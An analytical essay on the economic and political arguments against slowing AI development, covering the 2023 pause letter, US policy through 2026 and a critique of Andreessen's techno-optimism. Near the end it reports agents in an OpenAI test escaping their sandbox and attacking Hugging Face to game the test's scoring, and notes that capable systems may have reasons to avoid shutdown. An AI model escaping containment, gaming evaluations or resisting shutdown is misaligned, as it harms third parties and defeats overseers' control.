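# Economic Growth, Concentrated Control and Catastrophe Risk: The Case for Continuing AI Development

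## What the arguments claim and who makes them

The case for continuing AI development is a loose group of arguments against slowing the technology down. Its defenders include investors, economists, programmers and, since 2025, the government of the United States. They are responding to a worry, common among AI researchers, that machines more capable than people could escape human control or give a small group the means to kill on a vast scale. Some defenders reply that AI will make people so much richer and healthier that delay would do more harm than it prevents. Others say little about wealth but fear that a government or a cartel of companies strong enough to hold AI back would be worse than AI itself.

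Restraint here means any deliberate slowing, pausing, licensing or banning of AI development, whether by law, by treaty or by agreement among firms. An audit that doesn't affect the pace of development is not restraint. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including through a tyranny that nobody can ever end. Counting such a tyranny as a catastrophe puts the fears of both camps on the same scale. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run. No one can recall such a model once it is released.

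### Two arguments, four premises each

The growth argument runs like this:

1. AI will speed up the production of wealth, medicine and knowledge.
2. People live longer and better because of such gains, so a year of delay costs lives as well as money.
3. Restraint would delay the gains.
4. The delay would cost more than it would save, even counting the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

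The growth argument depends almost entirely on its fourth premise, which is easy to misread. The premise concerns only the risk that restraint would remove, which may be much smaller than the total risk from AI. It requires that B > Δp × L, where B is the benefits lost through a delay, Δp is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and L is everything humanity would lose in one. If a one-year pause cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, a year of AI's benefits would have to be worth more than a hundredth of everything humanity would lose by going extinct. Someone who thinks a pause would not reduce the risk, either because AI is safe or because pauses don't work, doesn't need to make this comparison.

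The control argument has different parts:

1. Restraint works only if somebody can decide who may build and run powerful AI, and can stop everyone else.
2. That somebody, a state or a few approved firms, would then have the best AI almost to itself.
3. People with such a monopoly could dominate everyone else, perhaps for good.
4. AI in many hands is less dangerous than that, because rivals can check one another.

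Here the fourth premise rests on an uncertain assumption about attack and defence. It looks strong if the danger is a would-be dictator, whom many well-armed rivals can resist, but weaker if the danger is an engineered virus, which needs only one maker.

Neither argument depends on the other. An economist may expect AI to double the rate of growth and be content for three licensed companies to run it. A civil libertarian may think the promised growth is exaggerated and still oppose a licensing law because he distrusts whoever would issue the licences. Evidence that AI adds little to growth would defeat the economist's argument but not affect the libertarian's. The two arguments can also conflict. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars, which few companies can pay, so the fastest way to get the benefits may concentrate power in the way the libertarian fears.

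### No new rules, no pause, or full speed

People often group three different conclusions together as the case for continuing AI development. The first is that governments should write no new rules for AI. The second is that nobody should pause its development, which still allows for safety tests, disclosure and liability. The third and most ambitious is that the state should promote AI with quick permits, public money and help for exporters.

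The growth argument as stated supports only the refusal to pause. Premise 3 barely applies to a rule that delays a developer by a week for testing. Opposing all new rules requires the further claim that small rules pile up, or that regulators cannot tell a minor rule from a ruinous one. Supporting active acceleration requires the claim that companies left alone would move too slowly, which is hard to believe of the AI industry. The control argument gives a reason to oppose licensing but none to subsidise giant firms. It might even favour a new rule, such as stronger antitrust law.

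### The letter, the statement and the replies of 2023

The dispute took its present form in 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for six months or longer. The signatories who drew attention included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (MIT Technology Review, *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?*, 2023). More than 30,000 people signed, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

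The organisers' proposed six-month pause, which no major laboratory adopted, was more limited than many critics supposed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* explained that it applied only to the largest training runs at the frontier, and that six months was too short for another country to catch up. As a precedent it cited the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, around the Asilomar conference of 1975. But the organisers also conceded that the work they had in mind would take longer than six months, and a rival might well catch up during a pause long enough to finish it.

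The second text was a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023. In it, scientists and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both signed. So did the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No Meta executive signed, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the same day. The sentence contains no policy, so a person could sign it and continue building AI, as the three chief executives did.

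In April 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's first deep-learning team, publicly opposed the pause the letter had proposed. The venture investor Marc Andreessen published an essay in June and, in October, a manifesto in which he called slowing AI a form of killing. At the end of October supporters of open models signed a joint statement, organised by Mozilla, warning that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

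### Who holds which position

Venture investors such as Andreessen usually accept both arguments. They also own shares in AI companies, which is a good reason to check the arguments' premises against evidence from other sources, though it does not refute the arguments.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then started a computing company. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members had funded much of the early research on AI risk. Verdon and his co-founders argue from physics that living things and markets tend to capture and use ever more energy, that intelligence is how they do it, and that people should help the process along. The argument is weakest where it moves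 from what nature tends to do to what people ought to do, but most of those who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably never relied on it. For them the label meant something closer to "build, and distrust anyone who would stop you". The founders also wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life, which makes them strange allies for anyone who argues for faster AI development because it would save human lives.

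Libertarians object to the precautionary principle's burden of proof, which requires those who want to do something that may cause serious harm to hold back until they have shown it to be safe. Free-market writers want permission to be the default instead. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* is the most enthusiastic example, and praises the American vice president for rejecting the principle.

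Growth economists support continued development less consistently. Charles Jones of Stanford and others build models that assign values to both extra consumption and extinction, and whether the models favour faster development depends on the inputs. Advocates of open-weight models, many of them academics and founders of small companies, rely on the argument about concentrated control. They object that only large firms could afford to comply with licensing, and that a model anyone can copy cannot pass the tests a regulator would set for a model whose weights are kept private.

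### How the arguments reached Washington

In February 2025 J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made both arguments in one sentence of his speech, saying that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He also advised suspicion whenever a very large company asks for safety rules, because he was concerned about regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it governs. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes his concession that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window". More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025)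 reported.

The White House turned the speech into a programme in July 2025. Its officials wrote in the AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They proposed to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws and to support open-weight models because they are useful to start-ups and researchers and have "geostrategic value". The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted the support for open-weight models. TIME reported that President Donald Trump promised on the day of the release to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. One of the accompanying orders sped up permits for large AI construction projects.

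The same plan also includes cautious passages that its admirers seldom quote. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It directs a federal testing centre to check whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also calls for every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for this requirement to be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. The plan therefore supports actively accelerating AI development without a pause, but it accepts some new rules, including this fairly strict one.

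Congress also had doubts about deregulation, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing state AI laws for ten years. In December Trump acted without Congress and signed an order to limit what states may regulate, with an exception for child protection, according to the Mexican daily Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*.

The policy was tested in September 2026, because this time the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump said whoever wins with AI wins, and that he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". *Why Trump will not yield to an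 AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traces the refusal to rivalry with China and adds that Trump and his allies regard the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving. The argument from rivalry is a version of the control argument in which Beijing is the monopolist, and the charge of self-interest is the point Vance made about incumbents the year before.

Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that Trump told the United Nations that month that AI should be called "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. So when he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" in a November post, quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), he was urging states to welcome the industry and the money it brings, not taking a position on machines that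 outthink everyone.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the end of September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Days later Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed dates, which CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee should have met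 to review compliance. These terms do not require any company to slow down.

Trump had restated the principle two weeks earlier, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. He said the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation" and anything that might "stifle" the technology. In the same week, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports, his Commerce Department was extending licence requirements for advanced chips to data centres in five more countries, to keep Chinese companies from using computing power offshore. These requirements count as restraint by the definition above, so as of early December 2026 Washington is enforcing a slowdown abroad while rejecting one at home.

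### What to do about catastrophe

Anyone who argues for continued AI development has to address the chance that it ends in an existential catastrophe. The simplest response is to deny that chance or call it too remote to act on. Trump comes close to this. He told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "almost completely good" with some "bad elements", and the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that he does not share the fear of losing control. A denial requires no calculation, but any new evidence about what AI systems do could undermine it.

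Economists more often accept some probability of extinction from AI and ask whether longer lives and higher incomes are worth the risk. The answer depends heavily on whose lives count and on how much an already rich person gains from becoming richer.

Defenders of the control argument say that stopping AI development could also lead to catastrophe, through either a world government that can never be removed or a rival dictatorship that reaches superintelligence alone. Some add the pandemics that AI might have helped prevent. When disaster is possible on either path, a small chance of extinction from AI is not enough to justify stopping. That chance has to be compared with the chance of catastrophe from stopping, and nobody has measured either one.

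## The 2023 manifesto's argument that slowing AI costs lives

On 16 October 2023, Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded. It runs to several thousand words of short declarations, most beginning "We believe", under headings such as Markets, Intelligence, Energy and The Enemy. Instead of footnotes, Andreessen lists "patron saints" for the reader to look up, including Beff Jezos of the e/acc movement and the fictional character John Galt. Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, counted 56 allies on the list and no one who disagrees with Andreessen.

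The passage on AI takes up only a few lines, but it relies on claims scattered through the earlier sections. Put in order, the argument is:

1. Societies, "like sharks, grow or die".
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely.
3. Intelligence drives technology, and AI is a "universal problem solver" that will greatly expand it.
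4. Many of the problems AI could solve kill people.
5. So "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".
6. Deaths that AI would have prevented, had nobody stopped it from existing, are "a form of murder".

The argument depends less on premises 1 and 2 than their place at the start suggests. Even if a society could stagnate for centuries without harm, delaying an AI that cured cancer would still lead to deaths it could have prevented.

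The weak step is from 4 to 5. Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and "wartime friendly fire" as common causes of death that AI can fix, though friendly fire is not a common one. More importantly, he moves from claiming that AI "can save lives" to claiming that "any deceleration" will cost lives. A six-month pause in training the largest language models wouldn't obviously delay software that stops cars from colliding. Even where slowing AI does delay a cure, the net effect on deaths depends on how many people the faster AI would kill.

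Matthew Yglesias calls this kind of reasoning a fallacy in Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*. He agrees that technology has been the main cause of human betterment but denies that this makes each new technology good, and gives cheaper ways of making fentanyl as a counterexample. One of his readers replied that techno-optimists believe activists and officials are the wrong people to decide which technologies to allow, not that every technology is good. This position is better than the manifesto's, but it is a claim about who should hold power and needs the control argument to support it.

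### What the manifesto does with catastrophe

Andreessen gives no probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The phrase "existential risk" appears once in the manifesto, first in a list of names for what he calls a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He writes that people who have absorbed these ideas suffer from resentment, and he promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted. In an essay that June, he had given reasons for dismissing the danger, but he gives none in the manifesto beyond saying that he believes in neither Utopia nor Apocalypse.

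The argument might be supported by Andreessen's general belief that technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. He lists examples such as the Green Revolution, which followed famine, and vaccines, which followed pandemics. In every case he lists, people survived the problem and then invented the remedy. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or none free to invent a remedy.

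Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) was more favorable to the lives-saved passage, saying that if Andreessen had stopped there, he would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself. This seems too generous, because showing that one risk is greater than another requires an estimate of both. In terms of the growth argument's fourth premise, B > Δp × L, Andreessen argues that B is large but leaves out Δp × L.

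### Killing, failing to save, and getting in the way

The charge of murder fails legally because murder is intentional killing, and people who want to pause AI don't intend anybody's death. The serious question is whether delaying a life-saving technology is as wrong as killing the people it would have saved.

Most people think that killing is worse than failing to save. A man who gives nothing to a malaria charity has in some sense let a child die, but nobody considers him as bad as a man who poisons one. A government that bans a technology falls somewhere between these cases, because it stops somebody else from rescuing people. If a man on a beach held back the lifeguard while a swimmer drowned, we would blame him far more than the sunbathers who did nothing, and some philosophers would say he killed the swimmer. Andreessen's wording, about AI that somebody "prevented from existing", describes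 this kind of obstruction, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss than many critics supposed.

But it matters why he held the lifeguard back. If the lifeguard was about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of bathers, the man was right to stop him, even though the swimmer drowned. Supporters of a pause think AI development poses a similar danger. They may be mistaken, but the only way to find out is to examine the risks of AI.

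Andreessen's defence of the line rests on a different distinction, between victims we can identify and victims who exist only as a statistic. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, James Pethokoukis asked him to defend the line, saying that some people found it extreme but that he himself thought it an obvious truth. Andreessen appealed to Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist who wrote about the seen and unseen effects of a policy. Andreessen argued that nobody sees the patients who die because a medical advance came late, but their deaths are "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

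This is right as a claim about the value of lives, and most governments already accept it. Officials who decide whether to install a crash barrier put a price on the deaths it would prevent without knowing who would have died. But two deaths can be equally bad even when the acts that caused them are not equally wrong. A transport minister who sets the motorway limit at 70 miles an hour instead of 50 knows that some people will die as a result. If that is murder, every transport minister is a murderer, and the word no longer describes a kind of act we could prosecute or even specially condemn.

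The murder rule also has to apply to people who hurry AI. If people who set a policy are responsible for everyone who would have lived under a different one, then those who hurry AI are responsible for everyone who dies because it came too soon. Either policy could cause more deaths. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's delay led to 600,000 deaths that AI would have prevented, which is 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. With about eight billion people alive, a delay that cut the chance of human extinction by one in 13,000 would save as many lives on average as it lost, even if we ignore everyone not yet born. Someone who thinks a pause would reduce the danger by less than that, or would increase it, can reject the pause on these numbers. But they have to commit to a view about how much a pause would change the risk of extinction. Both sides are then weighing deaths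 against deaths, and calling either policy murder doesn't help them decide.

### The claim without the word "murder"

Delay has victims, and institutions are bad at noticing them. A drug regulator who approves a dangerous medicine will face grieving families and a parliamentary inquiry. If she delays a good medicine for two years, people will die waiting for it, but their families will probably never learn that it existed. Regulators therefore have a standing incentive to be too slow. Anyone who proposes restraint should estimate how many people will die because of the delay, including those who would never know of it, and show that restraint would save more.

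I don't think any supporter of a pause has a good reason to refuse that demand for an estimate, but making the demand can't settle what the estimate will be. AI companies have the opposite bias, because they collect much of the reward for releasing a product early and bear only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Lawsuits can't hold them liable for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A fair accounting has to correct for both biases.

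The argument is strongest against a rule that keeps hospitals from using a diagnostic tool that trials have shown to reduce deaths. It is much weaker against a pause in training the next general model, because nobody can yet say which lives that model would save, or when.

### The precautionary principle

Andreessen blames most needless delay on the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral" and says would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. Lawyers use the name for rules of very different strength. The weak form requires only that uncertainty about a danger not be an excuse for doing nothing. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that states should not put off cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage merely because the science is incomplete. It is hard to find anyone who rejects this weak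 form, since people apply the same reasoning when they buy fire insurance without proof that their house will burn.

Libertarians object to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. Andreessen attacks this version, and told Pethokoukis that it works as a "universal solvent" against every new technology because a critic can always imagine some harm.

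Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, made a deeper objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm. A ban on genetically modified crops may protect an ecosystem, but it may also leave people hungry. If we must prove an action safe before taking it, we can neither impose the ban nor decline to impose it. The principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on the dangers that come easily to mind and overlook the others.

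This is as awkward for Andreessen as for supporters of a pause who rely on the strong form of the precautionary principle. His rule that any deceleration that leads to deaths is murder applies the same principle to restraint, treating it as the dangerous activity and forbidding it regardless of what harm the alternative might cause.

Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harms. When the worst outcome is terrible enough, he argued, governments may spend heavily to prevent it even if nobody can assign it a reliable probability. They must still consider what the precautions cost and look for cheaper ones, and they shouldn't take a precaution that creates a catastrophic risk of its own. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested a further limit in 2006, arguing that choosing the option with the least bad worst case makes sense only if the chooser has relatively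 little to gain by gambling.

Human extinction from AI seems like a natural candidate for Sunstein's narrower principle, but the two sides disagree about whether it meets the conditions. Growth economists would say that the potential gains from taking the risk are enormous, so Gardiner's limit rules out applying the principle. People who fear concentrated control would say that restraint also risks catastrophe, in the form of permanent tyranny. Both are substantive replies, and the manifesto would have been better if Andreessen had made them instead of attacking only the version of the principle that is easiest to refute.

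The Australian economist John Quiggin (2023) shows how a moderate can use the idea. He is not convinced by apocalyptic stories about AI, but he hasn't seen a convincing argument that such a catastrophe can't happen, or that it matters less than the dangers AI might reduce, for instance by making the world rich enough to lower the risk of nuclear war. So he would prefer, if possible, to slow down and understand the consequences before they become irreversible. He applies the same reasoning to fraud with cloned voices, where it is much less persuasive because a society can change its banking rules after it discovers the fraud.

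### Nuclear power as the precedent

Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power. He writes that the precautionary principle "was invented" to prevent its large-scale use, and that this was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. His claim about the mistake has much better support than his claim about the principle's origins, which is doubtful. Legal historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern.

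In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated how many deaths nuclear power had prevented by replacing fossil fuels. They multiplied the electricity that nuclear plants had produced by the deaths that pollution from coal and gas causes per unit of electricity, which gave an average estimate of 1.84 million deaths prevented. The industry outlet World Nuclear News reports in *Life-saving case for nuclear* that the calculation covers 1971 to 2009, that the upper estimate is over 7.5 million, and that nuclear power prevented about 76,000 deaths a year between 2000 and 2009. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power itself caused about 4,900 deaths over the whole period.

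The result depends on what would have replaced the reactors. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticized the study, and Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* that they had assumed nuclear power is the only major alternative to fossil fuels. The comparison with coal and gas is reasonable for the past, since solar panels could not have powered a country in 1980, but it gets less reliable the further one extends it into the future.

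Germany offers a cleaner test because its government shut down working reactors. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, it closed almost half of the country's nuclear plants at once and scheduled the rest for closure by 2022. In the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run had the reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths due to air pollution. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) puts those deaths at 1,100 a year, which implies a cost of nearly $8 million per death.

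In the peer-reviewed version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with pollution deaths still the largest part. They still conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident for the closures to look worthwhile.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and imported fossil fuel to replace them. Electricity prices rose, by more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, used those regional differences to estimate how far households cut their use of electricity and how many more people died in cold weather as a result. It estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold only 28 per cent of the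 population. Radiation from the accident killed almost nobody, but the paper cited, for comparison, an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant.

These studies use different methods and have different weaknesses, but they agree that fear of nuclear accidents has killed more people than the accidents have, and I see no good reason to doubt it. We can also use them to test the murder claim. Germany's ministers chose a policy that probably caused hundreds of deaths a year or more, and very few people would call that murder, though many would call it a terrible decision.

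Andreessen's account of the blame is weaker. He told Pethokoukis that President Nixon called for a thousand American reactors by 1980 (the manifesto gives the date as 2000) and then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approved no new plant for 40 years. Congress created the commission in 1974, and it opened in 1975, after Nixon had resigned. It authorised no new construction between 1978 and 2012, but it did grant operating licences to dozens of plants already under construction, and utilities cancelled many orders as demand slowed and interest rates rose. In an October 2023 column excerpted by the blog New Savanna (2023), Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* agreed that nuclear regulation had been too heavy-handed. He added that the industry has had similar trouble in countries with very different regulators, which suggests that the American commission isn't the whole explanation.

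### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Germany's nuclear case does show that a rich, well-educated democracy can respond to a vivid danger by choosing a less visible but deadlier one, in this case coal smoke. There is no reason to think that voters or regulators would be wiser about AI, and a bad AI accident might well lead to rules that cause more deaths than the accident did.

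The best evidence, however, comes from shutting down working reactors. Engineers had run them for decades, and economists could measure what replaced them. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have left existing systems such as GPT-4 in service. A closer parallel would be a delay in licensing a new type of reactor with an unknown accident rate, and the German and Japanese studies don't measure the effects of such a delay.

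Nuclear power and AI also differ in how bad the worst accident could be. Chernobyl, in 1986, was about as bad as a reactor accident has ever been. It killed some 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies later projected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. It ruined a region, but the rest of the world carried on and learned from it. Soviet engineers altered the control rods in their remaining reactors of the same design, just as American operators had overhauled their training after Three Mile Island in 1979. Most AI failures will also leave people able to learn from them, and the lesson of nuclear power applies to those. It doesn't apply to an accident that ends the process of learning from accidents, which is the kind the pause was meant to prevent.

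Nuclear power has an excellent safety record, but the industry has been heavily regulated. Some of the rules were surely wasteful. Still, the record doesn't show how safe reactors would have been without them, so it isn't evidence that AI would be safe without any. Yglesias thinks nuclear regulation is far too strict, but says the best amount is still not zero. He also notes that the public can't buy nuclear weapons at a store. Nuclear physics led to both a power source that governments should have restrained less and a weapon that almost everyone wants them to restrain, and people who worry about AI think it may turn out to resemble the weapon.

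### The critics and Andreessen's later replies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used nuclear power as an example against Andreessen in a response to his June essay. The engineers who built Chernobyl didn't want a meltdown, Patel wrote, so the good intentions of the people building a technology don't make it safe. One reader objected that the accident was an extreme case of operator error, but this somewhat supports Patel's argument, since AI will have operators too. Patel's point was that people can lose control of a machine that works for them. In the manifesto that October, Andreessen declared that people will always be the masters of technology and that "all the machines work for us".

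Klein's column was more about politics than AI. He called the manifesto "reactionary futurism" and noted that Andreessen writes at length about the nuclear plants that regulators stopped but never mentions the major progress in solar, wind and battery power, much of which public policy brought about. He also thought the manifesto's contempt for so much of society would turn people against the growth it promotes. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) went further and treated the whole outlook as an excuse for the power of elites. That charge could be true of Andreessen's motives, but it would not change how many lives AI might save.

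In the interview with Pethokoukis, Andreessen answered that Klein keeps getting closer to the truth but never reaches it. He praised an earlier essay in which Klein complained that Democrats had attached so many social conditions to new semiconductor plants that the plants might never open. Andreessen then exaggerated Klein's valid point about the burden of accumulated rules, saying that building such plants in America was impossible. About a year later, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was producing chips in volume in Arizona.

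He conceded more on risk. "All new technologies bring risks," he told Pethokoukis, and he called both technologists and the things they build "deeply flawed". He thought people should treat AI as they treated fire, using it for good purposes, dealing with the bad ones and carrying on. This is more reasonable than the manifesto's position that the fears are simply unwarranted, but it assumes that the bad uses will be small enough to deal with, as fires usually are. He also attributed much of the alarm about AI to sincere believers whom large companies were using to win favourable rules. That would be worth knowing if true, but it doesn't show whether the believers are right.

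Andreessen has not abandoned the argument. In August 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) again compared fears about AI with the old debate over nuclear power, and his firm reissued a podcast about the manifesto on New Year's Day 2026. But he has since added a claim that fits badly with the manifesto's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder. According to the interview summary in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers both expect change too soon, because eight billion people with messy lives will take time to adapt. In June 2026, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he said that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, and named regulation, policy choices and infrastructure.

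If so, many of the lives that AI could save depend more on hospitals, licensing boards and power lines than on the next model. Reducing the delays there might save many people. Pausing the training of larger models for a few months would then cause far fewer deaths than the manifesto implies, because those delays would have held up the cures anyway.

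## Whether the risk of an AI catastrophe can be set aside

If AI cannot cause a catastrophe, the growth argument is easy to make, because a delay would give up growth without preventing any disaster. Four months before the manifesto, Andreessen (2023) tried to show in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI poses no such danger. He argued that animals want things because evolution bred them to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He added that the fear is unscientific because those who hold it cannot say what would prove them wrong.

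Much of the passage is about the motives of people who warn of extinction. Andreessen suggested that they are inflating the importance of their work, are paid to worry, or have joined an apocalyptic cult. AI could still be dangerous even if all of that were true. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, yet he complained that Andreessen never answers the question he set himself. Jacobs also noticed that the essay describes the AI tutor in its opening pages as "infinitely compassionate", but describes AI as only code in the passage on extinction.

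### Whether something lifeless can pursue a goal

A chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate, and finds another route when its opponent blocks one, even though it isn't alive and doesn't care about winning. An AI agent is a program that takes many steps on its own to finish a task. Unlike a household appliance, it is trained to finish tasks by whatever means it can find. It pursues its task as the chess program pursues checkmate, but with a much wider choice of actions.

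The fear is that an AI could destroy people without hating them. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal recalls the standard example of the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that destroys people only because its makers told it to produce paperclips and people are in the way. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since it needs resources to finish the job and can't finish it after a shutdown. This reasoning explains what would be useful to a system but leaves open whether any real system would act on it.

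In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the two nonprofits found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it.

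So software that isn't alive did pursue a goal, and it harmed Hugging Face without being told to. The harm was the same whether or not the agents "wanted" anything in the way a person does. But their goal was narrow, and nobody died. The attack doesn't show that AI agents would aim at human extinction, could bring it about, or could carry on once people tried to stop them. It is good evidence that the risk of catastrophe is above zero, but it is of very little help in judging whether that risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

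### Whether anyone can test the fear

Andreessen's complaint about testing has better advocates, including Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims need to be falsifiable, or they turn into something like religious arguments.

Nobody can directly test whether AI will cause extinction, but people can test the steps that could lead to it: whether agents take harmful shortcuts that nobody asked for, whether they hide them, and whether they can do the practical work that a catastrophe would require. If agents had grown more capable without taking such shortcuts, the fear should have shrunk. Andreessen asked in 2023 how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone. Singal reports an attack that OpenAI noticed only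 when the victim told the company about it, which seems a reasonable sign.

The practical steps look harder. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, told Scripps News that a much smarter system might trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told the same outlet that making a pathogen is nothing like throwing Lego bricks on the floor and watching them assemble themselves, and that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too. Xing's objection is stronger than the toaster argument because it concerns a particular step and could be shown to be wrong. It makes one route to extinction less likely, at least for systems like today's.

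The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more general version of the point. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes him as saying that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that his own argument needs only one premise about intelligence, that each generation of models is smarter than the last until one is smarter than we are. That is a fair answer to the objection that superintelligence is a confused idea, but it leaves open the important question of whether a superintelligence could do without years of slow experiments.

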